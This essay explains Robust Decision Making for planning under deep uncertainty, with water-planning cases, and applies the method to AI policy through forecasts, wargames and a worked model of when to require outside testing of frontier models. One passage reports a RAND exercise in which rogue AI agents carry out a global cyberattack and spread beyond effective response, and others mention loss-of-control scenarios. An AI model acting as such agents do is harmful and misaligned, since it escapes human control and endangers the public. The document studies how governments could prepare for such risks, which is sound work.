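RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a cycle of four steps: structuring the decision, generating cases, discovering scenarios and weighing trade-offs. In a hypothetical town planning its water supply for the next 30 years, analysts would first meet the council, the water company and local farmers, and sort what they hear under four headings, abbreviated to XLRM.

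| Heading | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Conditions the decision-makers do not control | Rainfall, growth in demand |
| L: levers | Actions they could take | Repairing leaks, building a recycling plant |
| R: relationships | How actions and conditions produce results, usually a computer model | A simulation of the reservoir |
| M: measures | How people judge the results | Years with rationing, cost |

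The analysts then generate a set of futures, each combining one value for every uncertain condition. The town has only two such conditions, so a grid of 20 futures is enough for an illustration. A real analysis may have 40, and trying just three values of each would take about 12 quintillion runs. Analysts therefore draw a sample, often by Latin hypercube sampling. To produce 5,000 futures, the computer divides each condition's range into 5,000 slices, takes one value from each slice and combines the values of different conditions at random. The sample covers the full range of each condition but can miss rare combinations.

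Next, the computer tests the town's current plan in every future. The plan fails in a future if the town has to ration water in more than one of the 30 years.

| Growth in demand | Rain down 20% | Rain down 10% | Rain unchanged | Rain up 10% | Rain up 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| 20% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| 10% | Fails | Works | Works | Works | Works |
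| None | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |

### Scenario discovery

The pattern in 5,000 simulation runs with 40 conditions is too hard to see by eye, so analysts use scenario discovery, a statistical search for the combinations of conditions under which a policy fails. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. In traditional scenario planning, by contrast, a group chooses a few stories about the future through discussion.

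Many analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. Try cutting a thin slice from either end of each condition's range, and make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
3. Repeat, keeping a record of each smaller box.
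4. Let the analyst choose one box from the record.

The analyst judges a box by two figures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

High coverage means the box contains most of the failures, and high density means it contains few successes. For the town, PRIM produces the following boxes.

| Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
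|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 20 | 8 | 100% | 40% |
| Demand grows by 10% or more | 15 | 8 | 100% | 53% |
| Demand grows by 20% or more | 10 | 7 | 87.5% | 70% |
| Same, and rain rises by 10% at most | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Same, and rain does not rise | 6 | 6 | 75% | 100% |

With thousands of runs, the slices are much thinner, often around 5% of the remaining runs. Raising one of the two figures usually lowers the other, as in the last row, and analysts also prefer a box with few conditions because it is easier to remember. Here they might choose the fourth box and tell the council that the plan fails if demand grows by at least 20%, unless rainfall rises a lot. The density of 87.5% depends on which futures the analysts simulated, so it is not the chance of a water shortage in such a future.

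The council can now revise its plan and have the analysts run the new versions through the same futures. Suppose a recycling plant would cost $60 million and cut the eight failures to one, while repairing leaks would cost $15 million and cut them to four. RDM does not determine whether avoiding three more failures is worth another $45 million. The council might instead ask for a cheaper version, such as building the plant only if demand passes a certain level, which the analysts would then test in the same way.

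### The 2003 sustainability demonstration

Lempert and colleagues gave the first full demonstration of the method on a long-term problem. They asked what governments should do in the near term to secure both economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. People who expected pollution and scarcity to end growth had argued for decades with people who expected human ingenuity to overcome both, and neither side could prove the other wrong. The team did not offer policy advice, because its model was too simple and a panel of RAND experts stood in for the people a real policy would affect.

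The team generated futures with an adapted version of Wonderland, a small model that tracks the economy, population and environment of two regions, the "North" (the wealthy countries of the OECD) and the "South" (all other countries). The adapted model has 43 inputs, and the team accepted only values that fitted past trends and the range of existing forecasts. In the model, pollution does no lasting damage until it passes a threshold that nobody can see beforehand. Once damage appears, a later generation of decision-makers takes over and chooses policies according to its own values, which are also uncertain. The present generation's main policy tool is a pollution tax that speeds up "decoupling", the rate at which pollution per unit of economic output falls.

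The team used four measures of success so that people with different values could each find one that fit. Two combined income and life expectancy, one for the North and one for the world. The other two added the condition of the environment to these. Each measure was an average yearly rate of improvement, weighted toward the near future. On the world measure without the environment, the twentieth century scores 2.1% a year, while the 1930s and 1940s score less than 1%. A regret of one percentage point is therefore about as bad as replacing the century with a hundred years of depression and world war. The team called a regret of more than two points "overwhelming".

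The first candidates were 16 fixed policies, which sped up decoupling by zero, one, two or four percentage points in each region. "Slight Speed-Up", with one point in both, had little regret in almost all of a grid of 121 futures on the measure that covered only the North and excluded the environment. On the measure that covered the whole world and included the environment, its regret was overwhelming in futures where the economy grew faster than decoupling could offset. "Crash Effort", with two points in the North and four in the South, did well in those futures but wasted a great deal of money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away anyway. A computer search found overwhelming failures for each of the 16 policies on at least one measure.

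An ordinary scenario exercise could have missed this weakness in Slight Speed-Up. The team recreated three well-known scenarios from the Global Scenario Group, an international body of researchers: a continuation of present trends, a slide into "Barbarization" and a "Great Transition" to new values. Slight Speed-Up had a regret of no more than 0.1 points on every measure in all three. It would have looked robust to anyone who tested only those scenarios, but a small change in the assumptions behind Barbarization made it fail badly.

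The team then tried policies that set a target and adjusted the effort each year to reach it. One of them, "No Increase", required decoupling to keep pace with economic growth in both regions after 2010. It did well across the original grid, so the team searched by computer for its worst future, starting from 500 random points. In that future, speeding up decoupling in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past, and enforcing the target anyway wrecked the southern economy. No Increase scored −7% a year, against 6% for the best alternative, a regret of 13 points. It also failed in much milder futures, where that cost was only a little over three times its past level.

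The next revision, "Safety Valve", addressed this failure by keeping the same target but having governments relax it whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of a region's output. It did about as well as No Increase in most futures and much better where growth was fast and decoupling was slow.

In Safety Valve's worst case, southern economies grew by 6.2% a year, cleaning up was expensive, and people's health was very sensitive to pollution. Because the policy limited costs, governments did little, and waves of epidemics killed much of the southern population. The policy scored −10%. The best available alternative, which set looser targets but enforced them at any cost, scored −2%, so no policy in the model led to a good result. This future was also perverse, because its southern decision-makers placed no value on human health. A real group of participants might have rejected it as implausible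 or added policy options such as public health programmes. The team stopped revising here and asked how much weight to give the remaining failures.

### How probability returns

To answer this, the team drew 5,000 futures and kept the 2,278 with plausible population figures. Safety Valve had a regret above two points in 51 of them. Among the alternatives, the one that did best on average in those 51 futures allowed pollution to grow by 1% in the North and 2% in the South, and enforced these limits whatever the cost. Let φ be the number of times more likely each of the 51 futures is than each of the other 2,227. The expected regret of a policy is then

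E = (2,227 × S + φ × 51 × F) ÷ (2,227 + φ × 51)

where S is the policy's average regret in the futures where Safety Valve succeeds and F is its average regret in the futures where Safety Valve fails. If φ is 1, all futures are equally likely and the 51 have a combined chance of 2.2%. The two policies have the same expected regret when φ is nearly 10, which gives the 51 futures a combined chance of a little under 19%. Policymakers who accept the model should keep Safety Valve unless they think that chance is higher.

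The team only had to agree on whether the probability of one group of futures was above or below a stated figure, which is much easier than agreeing on probabilities for 43 inputs. But the figure of ten, like any result based on a count of simulated failures, depends partly on how the team drew its sample.

### The Colorado River Basin study

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states. A 1922 compact divided 15 million acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) equally between the upper and lower states, and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the main dams, and the seven states began studying whether the river could meet these commitments until 2060. The bureau had RAND test RDM in a pilot project, then adopted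 it for the study itself.

The analysts assembled 1,959 possible sequences of river flow from historical records, evidence of ancient climates and climate models. They combined these with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. They ran each future through the bureau's existing model, which simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month. They concentrated on two tests of success. The upper states had to deliver an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the lower states over any ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, had to stay above 1,000 feet.

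Existing management failed both tests in many futures. Scenario discovery showed that the lower states were vulnerable if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions appear in the historical record. In the climate projections, all of which were at least 2°F warmer, they could occur even if rain and snow increased by a few per cent. The upper states' main vulnerability was a lasting decline in supply, which appeared only in the climate projections.

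The participants then put together four portfolios of measures, including conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One emphasised reliability and another the environment. A third combined all the measures from both, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. In the simulations, each measure began when reservoir levels or river flow fell below a set point. In futures with declining supply, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the reliability and combined portfolios, which cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well.

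After the study, the states and the bureau went ahead with developing the measures that carried the least regret. The options most participants agreed on cost less but were also less able to prevent shortages. Evan Bloom, who extended the analysis in a 2015 RAND dissertation, estimated that probably none of the portfolios would be enough if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30% or more. The region would then need larger changes, such as new water prices and markets. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, a 2022 article on the basin, cites the unexpected severity and length of the continuing drought as evidence that the river's future is still deeply uncertain.

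### Evidence that the method helps

Researchers have seldom tested whether this kind of analysis improves decisions. In the most relevant experiment, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a way of managing a fishery with several goals and a great deal of uncertainty. Participants explored a large set of options with a computer tool, which presented the uncertainty as scenarios to one group and as forecasts to the other. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

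This is evidence that presentation affects choice, but a robust choice is not always a better one. If the worst futures are very unlikely, more attention to them could make people too cautious, which is also the usual complaint about the maximin rule. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Columbia University's description of the project, starts from the broader suggestion that scenarios help planners restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. RDM depends heavily on that kind of redesign, but both groups explored the options similarly, which gives little support to the idea that scenarios help with it.

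There is also little evidence on scenarios in general. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two tested the effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. Participants also rated their own decisions as better, though such ratings are weak evidence that the decisions improved.

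Good analysis may also have no effect on policy. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on environmental scenarios, lists common reasons: the information is irrelevant to the decision, key people do not support the exercise, or it does not fit the organisation's routines. The Colorado study avoided most of these problems because the agency and states that would act on the results ran it. An alliance of ten large US water utilities now recommends such methods as best practice. The endorsement shows that practitioners find the methods useful, but not that the methods have made customers' water supply more reliable. RDM's developers have called for much more evaluation.

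### Models that are too narrow

An ensemble can contain only the futures its model can produce. When Lempert and colleagues were choosing a model for their demonstration, they considered International Futures, a far more detailed simulation covering 162 countries. They rejected it because its equations assumed that markets would keep allocating resources effectively throughout the century, so no run could produce the breakdown of markets and institutions that some participants in the debate feared. Wonderland also had gaps. For instance, it left out education, so nobody could use it to test whether better schools would be a robust policy.

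They reply that analysts should judge such a model by its breadth. If the model cannot generate a plausible future that someone in the debate describes, the analysts should change it or add a second model based on a rival theory. This works well for known disagreements if the analysts invite the people who disagree, but it does not help with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Even when a model is broad enough, analysts can examine too little of it. In a study published in 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two in 1,611 futures. They concluded that the combination was the most robust, but based this on only six of the model's 30 uncertain inputs. They then had a computer search the other inputs for futures that would contradict their conclusion. The search, which was limited to futures the model could produce,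 ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible counterexample.

### Surprises

To account for surprises, the sustainability team presented the case for Safety Valve to their panel of experts and challenged them to find ways it could fail. The panel proposed a technological leap that doubled the rate of decoupling starting in 2030, a global epidemic that doubled death rates for 20 years, and future generations who lived in virtual worlds and cared about nothing familiar to people today. These surprises altered the relationships inside the model, so the team had to rewrite parts of it.

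None of the three weakened Safety Valve much, though the technological leap weakened it the most. With leaps included in the sample, the policy failed in 61 of 2,264 futures. Another policy became the better choice once each failing future was about five times as likely as each of the others, instead of nearly ten. The combined probability of the failing futures at which policymakers should switch fell from almost 19% to about 12%.

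Three surprises from one panel are a weak test, and the team acknowledged that the experts could probably have found something worse with more time or a better process. They hoped that a wide enough ensemble would include a future close to whatever happened, even if it happened for reasons nobody had thought of. For example, a water system designed for a severe drought will also cope better if a pipeline breaks. But this works only for surprises whose effects resemble something in the ensemble, so a policy that had passed every test could still fail under a new kind of surprise.

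### Cost

RDM can be expensive, mainly because it requires building a model that is fast enough to run thousands of times and detailed enough to include the policies under discussion. Its developers concede that many organisations cannot use it for this reason. Computing has become cheap and several software packages for the analysis are free, but a full search for robust policies in a realistic model can still require thousands of runs for each of thousands of futures. Researchers are working on ways to use fewer futures and on simpler models that participants and experts can build together quickly.

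In the Colorado basin, the bureau already had a trusted model, decades of data and a decision worth billions of dollars a year, so the analysis was cheap compared with what was at stake. An organisation without a model would have to spend much more, and its first model would deserve less trust.

### The demand for one number

Officials often want a single figure to plan for and may take one from the analysis even if its authors meant to discourage this. The Colorado study's climate-model projections showed the river's typical flow falling by about 9% over the next 50 years. Inkstain's *Plan for a specific bad news future on the Colorado* (2014) describes how people seized on that figure and argued for measures to fit it, although it was the middle result from only one of the study's sources of river flows. A plan built around a 9% decline could fail if the decline was 20%, and would cost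 more than necessary if there was none.

Defenders of RDM answer that a single forecast is also easy for opponents to attack. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) contrasts RDM with the practice of producing one probabilistic forecast, which people may contest, and then finding the best solution for it. Opponents can then dispute the forecast and avoid discussing the policy.

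RDM can still give officials a number, the odds at which the preferred policy changes. Bloom's figure of about 30% for the Colorado and the odds of nearly ten to one for Safety Valve are both examples. An official who is sure that the chance of a severe decline is well below 30% can approve one of the existing portfolios without an exact estimate. If officials disagree about whether the chance is above or below 30%, the analysis cannot resolve their disagreement.

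## Scenarios and stress tests for AI policy

Robust Decision Making has long been used in water planning but has a very short record in AI policy. Discussions of AI under deep uncertainty often fail to distinguish between writing scenarios of how AI could develop, acting out a crisis with officials and experts, and computing how policies perform over many simulated futures. Governments and research groups have written many AI scenarios and run dozens of crisis games, but they have rarely simulated how policies perform, and the fullest study of that kind concerns economic growth and inequality rather than dangerous models.

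### Scenarios without a test

Some scenario work is only descriptive. The OECD paper *AI's potential futures* sets out ten benefits, ten risks and ten priority actions, such as clear liability rules, but does not compare how the actions would perform in different futures.

Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a workshop based on two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI progress slows, and underemployment and unstable incomes spread without a rise in headline unemployment. In the fast one, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that participants looked for measures worth starting now in either case and then voted on them. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, sorts views on AI and work into excited, alarmed and patient camps and also looks for policies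 that make sense whichever camp is right. These exercises show which measures people expect to work across different futures, and an RDM analysis would then test whether they do.

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing strategy documents, set out six archetypal strategies and ended with several "no-regret" steps that a government could take as a foundation before settling on a full strategy. Few measures could have zero regret, in the technical sense, in every future, so in practice the term tends to mean that a measure is fairly cheap and does some good in all the futures considered.

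### What AGI forecasts are good for

Many AI scenarios depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasts of its arrival. They define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, but the forecasts use several definitions.

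| Method and target | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Same surveys: full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |
| Metaculus forecasters: AGI by the website's own criteria | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Model comparing available computing power with the brain's | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with updated trends) |

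All four estimates moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues consider the direction of the shift a robust signal but have little confidence in any particular year. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI before it arrives, and an analysis of 95 older AI predictions found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from past failed predictions. The wording of the question also matters. In the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Part of that gap is reasonable, because full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since forecasters and AI developers share social networks and incentives and may be making the same mistakes.

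Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a predicted date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They choose contingencies that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle. Forecasters' disagreements about AI can help governments choose scenarios because they show which conditions to vary. The review identifies three: whether more computing power and data will be enough to reach AGI, how quickly the economy will adopt it, and how fast capabilities will grow once AI does much of the research. Rapid progress inside laboratories combined with slow adoption outside, for example, could leave a government unaware of how far AI had advanced.

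Planners still have to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to include, but that takes less precision than choosing a date. Sarma and colleagues also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help an official much in judging whether a given policy would change that chance. Officials can examine that question directly by testing policies in each scenario.

### Acting out a crisis

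*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, all using a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. They had to work out what the attack meant for the United States, discuss possible responses and recommend one.

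Participants favoured very different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, and some of these responses ruled out others. A government might want China's help against a rogue agent, for example, but would be unlikely to ask for it if China had launched the attack. Participants therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly.

Many also thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that responding effectively to a rogue agent might be almost impossible once it had spread as widely as in the scenario. They set three priorities for the years before such a crisis: rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

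The finding about attribution is useful because it would matter in many kinds of attack. The pessimism about rogue agents is harder to interpret, since the scenario's designers had decided how far the agents would spread. The four runs examined in detail how people acted in one column of a decision table, so they could not show whether the same priorities would be right in the other columns. Sarma and colleagues note that in exercises on another scenario in the series, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

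Intelligence Rising, a longer-running game, covers the years before a crisis. Players act for governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. In these games, companies usually raced, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Governments reacted slowly. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, and good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

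The evidence consists of the three senior facilitators' recollections, which an outside specialist gathered using a structured method. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race, so how often players raced is weak evidence of how likely a real race is. The accounts of how agreements broke down are more informative. Players found it hard to trust one another even after agreeing to slow down, and deception was common. A policy analyst could include distrust and deception as conditions in a stress test.

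### Computing how policies perform

Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, used RDM to analyze automation policy, comparing 81 packages of incentives and disincentives across thousands of simulated futures. The economic model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over human work, from vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. The uncertain inputs include the speed of automation, productivity gains and how strongly production tasks depend on one another. Sytsma measured growth in income and inequality, the regret of each package, and the share of futures in which it met a given goal.

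Strong incentives for vertical automation appeared in all the best packages, whatever the goal. Whether to encourage horizontal automation as well depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. Transformative growth required much more specific combinations of technology and policy than moderate growth did.

The result on vertical automation held across different goals, but it comes from one model of the economy, and economists disagree about far more than that model's settings. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, while Anton Korinek's scenarios reach economic growth of 18% a year. The outcomes in the vertical automation study are income and inequality, so it cannot help a government decide what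 to do about a dangerous AI model.

A pilot from August 2026 covers dangerous models but replaces the simulation with ratings. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, assembled 28 scenarios of four kinds: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each kind they fixed three either-or dimensions in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fill the combinations. They then listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater judges:

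- whether the capability would meet a need;
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time;
- whether anything else could replace it;
- how effective it would be, and how much harm it would do to others.

Analysts can apply several decision rules to the same ratings. One rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without serious side effects. A stricter rule counts only those in which it changes the course of the crisis. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. But under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed systems ranked first with 32%. If most rankings stayed this similar in a full study, a government could start work on coordination before agreeing how cautious to be.

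The team had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the rankings mainly illustrate the method. Because every scenario has equal weight, the rankings also depend heavily on which scenarios are chosen. Mengesha and colleagues cite a US precedent: 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, and this skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a fuller application. It recommends that AI governance researchers build simulations in which developers, governments and users each follow their own rules. A computer would search for policies that no alternative beats on every goal, then test them in tens of thousands of futures. The series outlines models for fairness and for existential risk but does not run them.

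### A worked example: when to require outside testing

Suppose a government wants independent experts to test frontier models before release, and has to decide when to start work on the requirement. The XLRM headings might contain the following. The figures are invented, except for the two fastest doubling times, which come from the trend in software tasks.

| Heading | Item | Range or options |
|---|---|---|
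| X: uncertainties | Time for the length of tasks AI can complete to double | 4 to 24 months |
| | Task length at which an untested release becomes dangerous | 4 to 256 working days |
| | Share of dangerous models that testers recognise | 20% to 90% |
| | Lead over developers outside the law's reach | 3 to 24 months |
| L: levers | When work on the requirement starts | Now, or after more evidence |
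| | Testers' access before release | 2 to 12 weeks |
| R: relationships | Growth in capability, accuracy of tests, developers' reactions | A simulation |
| M: measures | Dangerous models released before testing begins | None |
| | Testing before any model is dangerous | At most 5 years |

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that testers recognise every dangerous model and that all developers comply. Leading systems can now complete tasks that take a skilled person one working day. If a release becomes dangerous after n more doublings, and each takes D months, then

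months until danger = n × D

Passing the law takes 18 months, and testers need another 12 to hire staff and develop tests. If the government starts now, testing begins in month 30, which is late if danger arrives before then and early if it arrives after month 90.

| Dangerous task length | Doubling in 4 months | In 7 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days (2 doublings) | Late | Late | Late | Works |
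| 16 days (4 doublings) | Late | Late | Works | Early |
| 64 days (6 doublings) | Late | Works | Works | Early |
| 256 days (8 doublings) | Works | Works | Early | Early |

The plan fails in two opposite corners. Scenario discovery might describe the upper-left corner as "danger at 16 days or less, and doubling in 12 months or less". That box contains five of the six late futures, so its coverage is 83%. It contains six futures in total, so its density is also 83%. Legislators can discuss whether those conditions are likely without agreeing on a date for AGI.

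Waiting until AI can complete four-day tasks would reduce the early failures from four to two but increase the late ones from six to ten. Training testers and developing tests while the bill is in progress would cut preparation from 30 months to 18, which would reduce the late failures from six to three and leave the early ones at four. In this model, faster preparation helps more than better timing. This comparison gives both kinds of failure equal weight, but a government that considers a late start far worse would have even more reason to begin preparing now.

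The next step would be to relax the assumptions. If testers recognise only half of the dangerous models, the other half reach the public even in the futures marked "Works". Giving testers longer access might improve the tests, but it would also give developers the law doesn't cover more time to catch up.

### The lack of a validated model

The formula above is far too simple for a real decision, and nobody has validated a better one. Sarma and colleagues found that most of the influential models of AI progress each came from a single team or individual, and that other researchers had not systematically tried to reproduce them. Estimates of some important inputs, such as the brain's computing power, differ by orders of magnitude.

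The usual defence of exploratory models is that they can reveal failures without predicting anything. This works well when a policy fails the test. A plan that takes 30 months is too slow if danger arrives in 16, and a more sophisticated model would not change that. The defence is weaker when a policy passes, because the model may have left out whatever would make it fail. A model that assumes steady doubling, for instance, excludes both a sudden breakthrough and a long stall. Analysts could build several models around the disagreements that Sarma and colleagues describe and rely only on conclusions that hold in all of them, though these would probably be few and rather general.

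### Rivals that respond

In the worked example, AI progresses at the same speed whatever the government does. Real developers might rush to release models before testing begins, or speed up because a competitor has slowed down. Forecasts can also speed up development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage.

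Game theory gives some idea of how much these reactions matter. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause (0) to full speed (1), while safety advances at a fixed speed g between the two. Once the leading firm is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Starting level with safety, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing forever if

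λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1 a year, the threshold is 5% a year.

That formula compares what the firms would earn together, but each firm also has to consider what its rival will do. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of these two patterns, only racing can last when the risk is low and only pacing can last when it is high. Either can last in between. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Outside testing might therefore encourage restraint if it revealed those capabilities earlier, an effect that the simple timing model leaves out. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that shared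 risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation in a race between countries.

These models assume idealised players, and their numbers are not estimates. But an RDM analysis can treat rivals' reaction as uncertain and test every policy both with rivals that race and with rivals that hold back. In the middle range of risk, even someone who knew the exact danger could not tell which reaction to expect, so a policy that works only when rivals hold back is not robust.

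### Shared blind spots

Agreement among participants is weak evidence if they all start from the same assumptions. The four groups in Robot Insurgency faced the same scenario, and one small team chose and rated the scenarios in the capabilities pilot. In role-playing exercises, Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing Democratic and Republican presidents, which makes it doubtful that they could play Chinese leaders convincingly. Using AI does not necessarily add an outside view. Language models drafted most of the RAND forecasting review, and its human authors had to watch for blind spots that the models might share.

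Organisers can recruit people who disagree. They can also fix the dimensions of their scenarios in advance, as Mengesha and colleagues did, so that they have to consider combinations nobody would have picked. But Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dimensions still limits what anyone can find, just as the choice of model limits a computer search.

Exercises and simulations can each fill some of the other's gaps. When players react in a way that the model does not allow, analysts can add that reaction to the model. Organisers can also base an exercise on a future in which the policy failed in simulation, instead of inventing a scenario. In the worked example, the scenario for one such exercise would start 16 months from now, with AI completing 16-day tasks and the testing bill still two months from becoming law.

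## Plans that change as evidence arrives

A government that can't tell which future it faces can begin with measures that are worthwhile in most futures, keep later measures available, and agree in advance what evidence would make it switch. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1927 that governments should treat policies as experiments. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, advised people who do not know a technology's side effects to prefer decisions they can correct.

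An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of actions in which planners move from one to the next depending on what they observe. They watch indicators, called signposts, and start a prepared action when a signpost reaches an agreed value, called a trigger. RAND's Safety Valve policy worked similarly, with yearly cost as its signpost.

### Drawing the pathways

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined two earlier methods into one procedure. They tried it on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. Planners who follow the procedure take eight steps:

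1. Define success in measurable terms and list the main uncertainties. For the lake, success meant no floods, a water shortage no more than once in ten years, and no harm to nature over the next century.
2. Compare the present situation and a range of possible futures with that definition, to see where and when it would fail without new policies.
3. Collect possible actions.
4. Estimate how long each action would keep meeting the goals in each future, and drop the ineffective ones.
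5. Join the remaining actions into pathways, so that a new action takes over when the one before it stops being enough.
6. Pick two to four preferred pathways that reflect different views of what matters.
7. Choose signposts and triggers, and prepare corrective actions for each pathway.
8. Write down what to do now, what to do now to keep later actions possible, and what to monitor.

The fourth step depends on the adaptation tipping point, the condition under which an action no longer meets the goals. A dike, for example, might cope with one metre of sea-level rise. Planners need scenarios only to estimate when the sea will have risen that far, a date Haasnoot and colleagues call the action's "sell-by date". A rough date is enough, such as 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. When climate scientists revise their projections, planners can change the dates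 and keep the rest of the plan.

The result looks like a metro map, with time running from left to right and each action drawn as a line. In one hypothetical example, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners can then switch to any of four actions. Actions A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B works for only about five years, after which planners have to switch to another action. Action C works for the rest of the century except in one climate scenario. The map shows nine routes, and a scorecard beside it compares their costs and side effects.

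The team estimated that existing policy for the IJsselmeer would be enough for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add about ten more. They also found that some actions ruled out others. As the sea rises, the Dutch can let the lake rise with it, so that surplus water still drains out by gravity, or they can use large pumps to keep the lake level down. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer raise the lake to store extra fresh water for droughts.

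The team heavily simplified the case and offered it as an illustration. They also quote an earlier warning that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that watching one plan over time cannot prove it either unless a competing plan runs in parallel. No country runs two plans for the same river delta, so that comparison is not available.

### How early a trigger must be

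A trigger set at the tipping point itself is too late, because the next action takes time to prepare. Suppose an indicator stands at x and doubles every T months. After L months it will have reached x × 2^(L/T). If the response takes L months and harm begins at a danger level D, the response is ready in time only if

x × 2^(L/T) ≤ D

Dividing both sides by 2^(L/T) gives the highest safe trigger:

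trigger ≤ D × 2^(−L/T)

The table shows this limit as a share of the danger level.

| Doubling time | Response takes 6 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 84% | 59% | 50% |
| 12 months | 71% | 35% | 25% |
| 6 months | 50% | 12.5% (one eighth) | 6.3% |
| 4 months | 35% | 4.4% (about one twenty-third) | 1.6% |

L has to cover the whole time between the indicator crossing the trigger and the response taking effect. If officials measure the indicator every six months, it may cross the trigger just after a measurement and go unnoticed for almost six months, so a response that takes 18 months needs an L of 24 months. If the indicator doubles every four months, the longer L lowers the trigger from one twenty-third of the danger level to one sixty-fourth.

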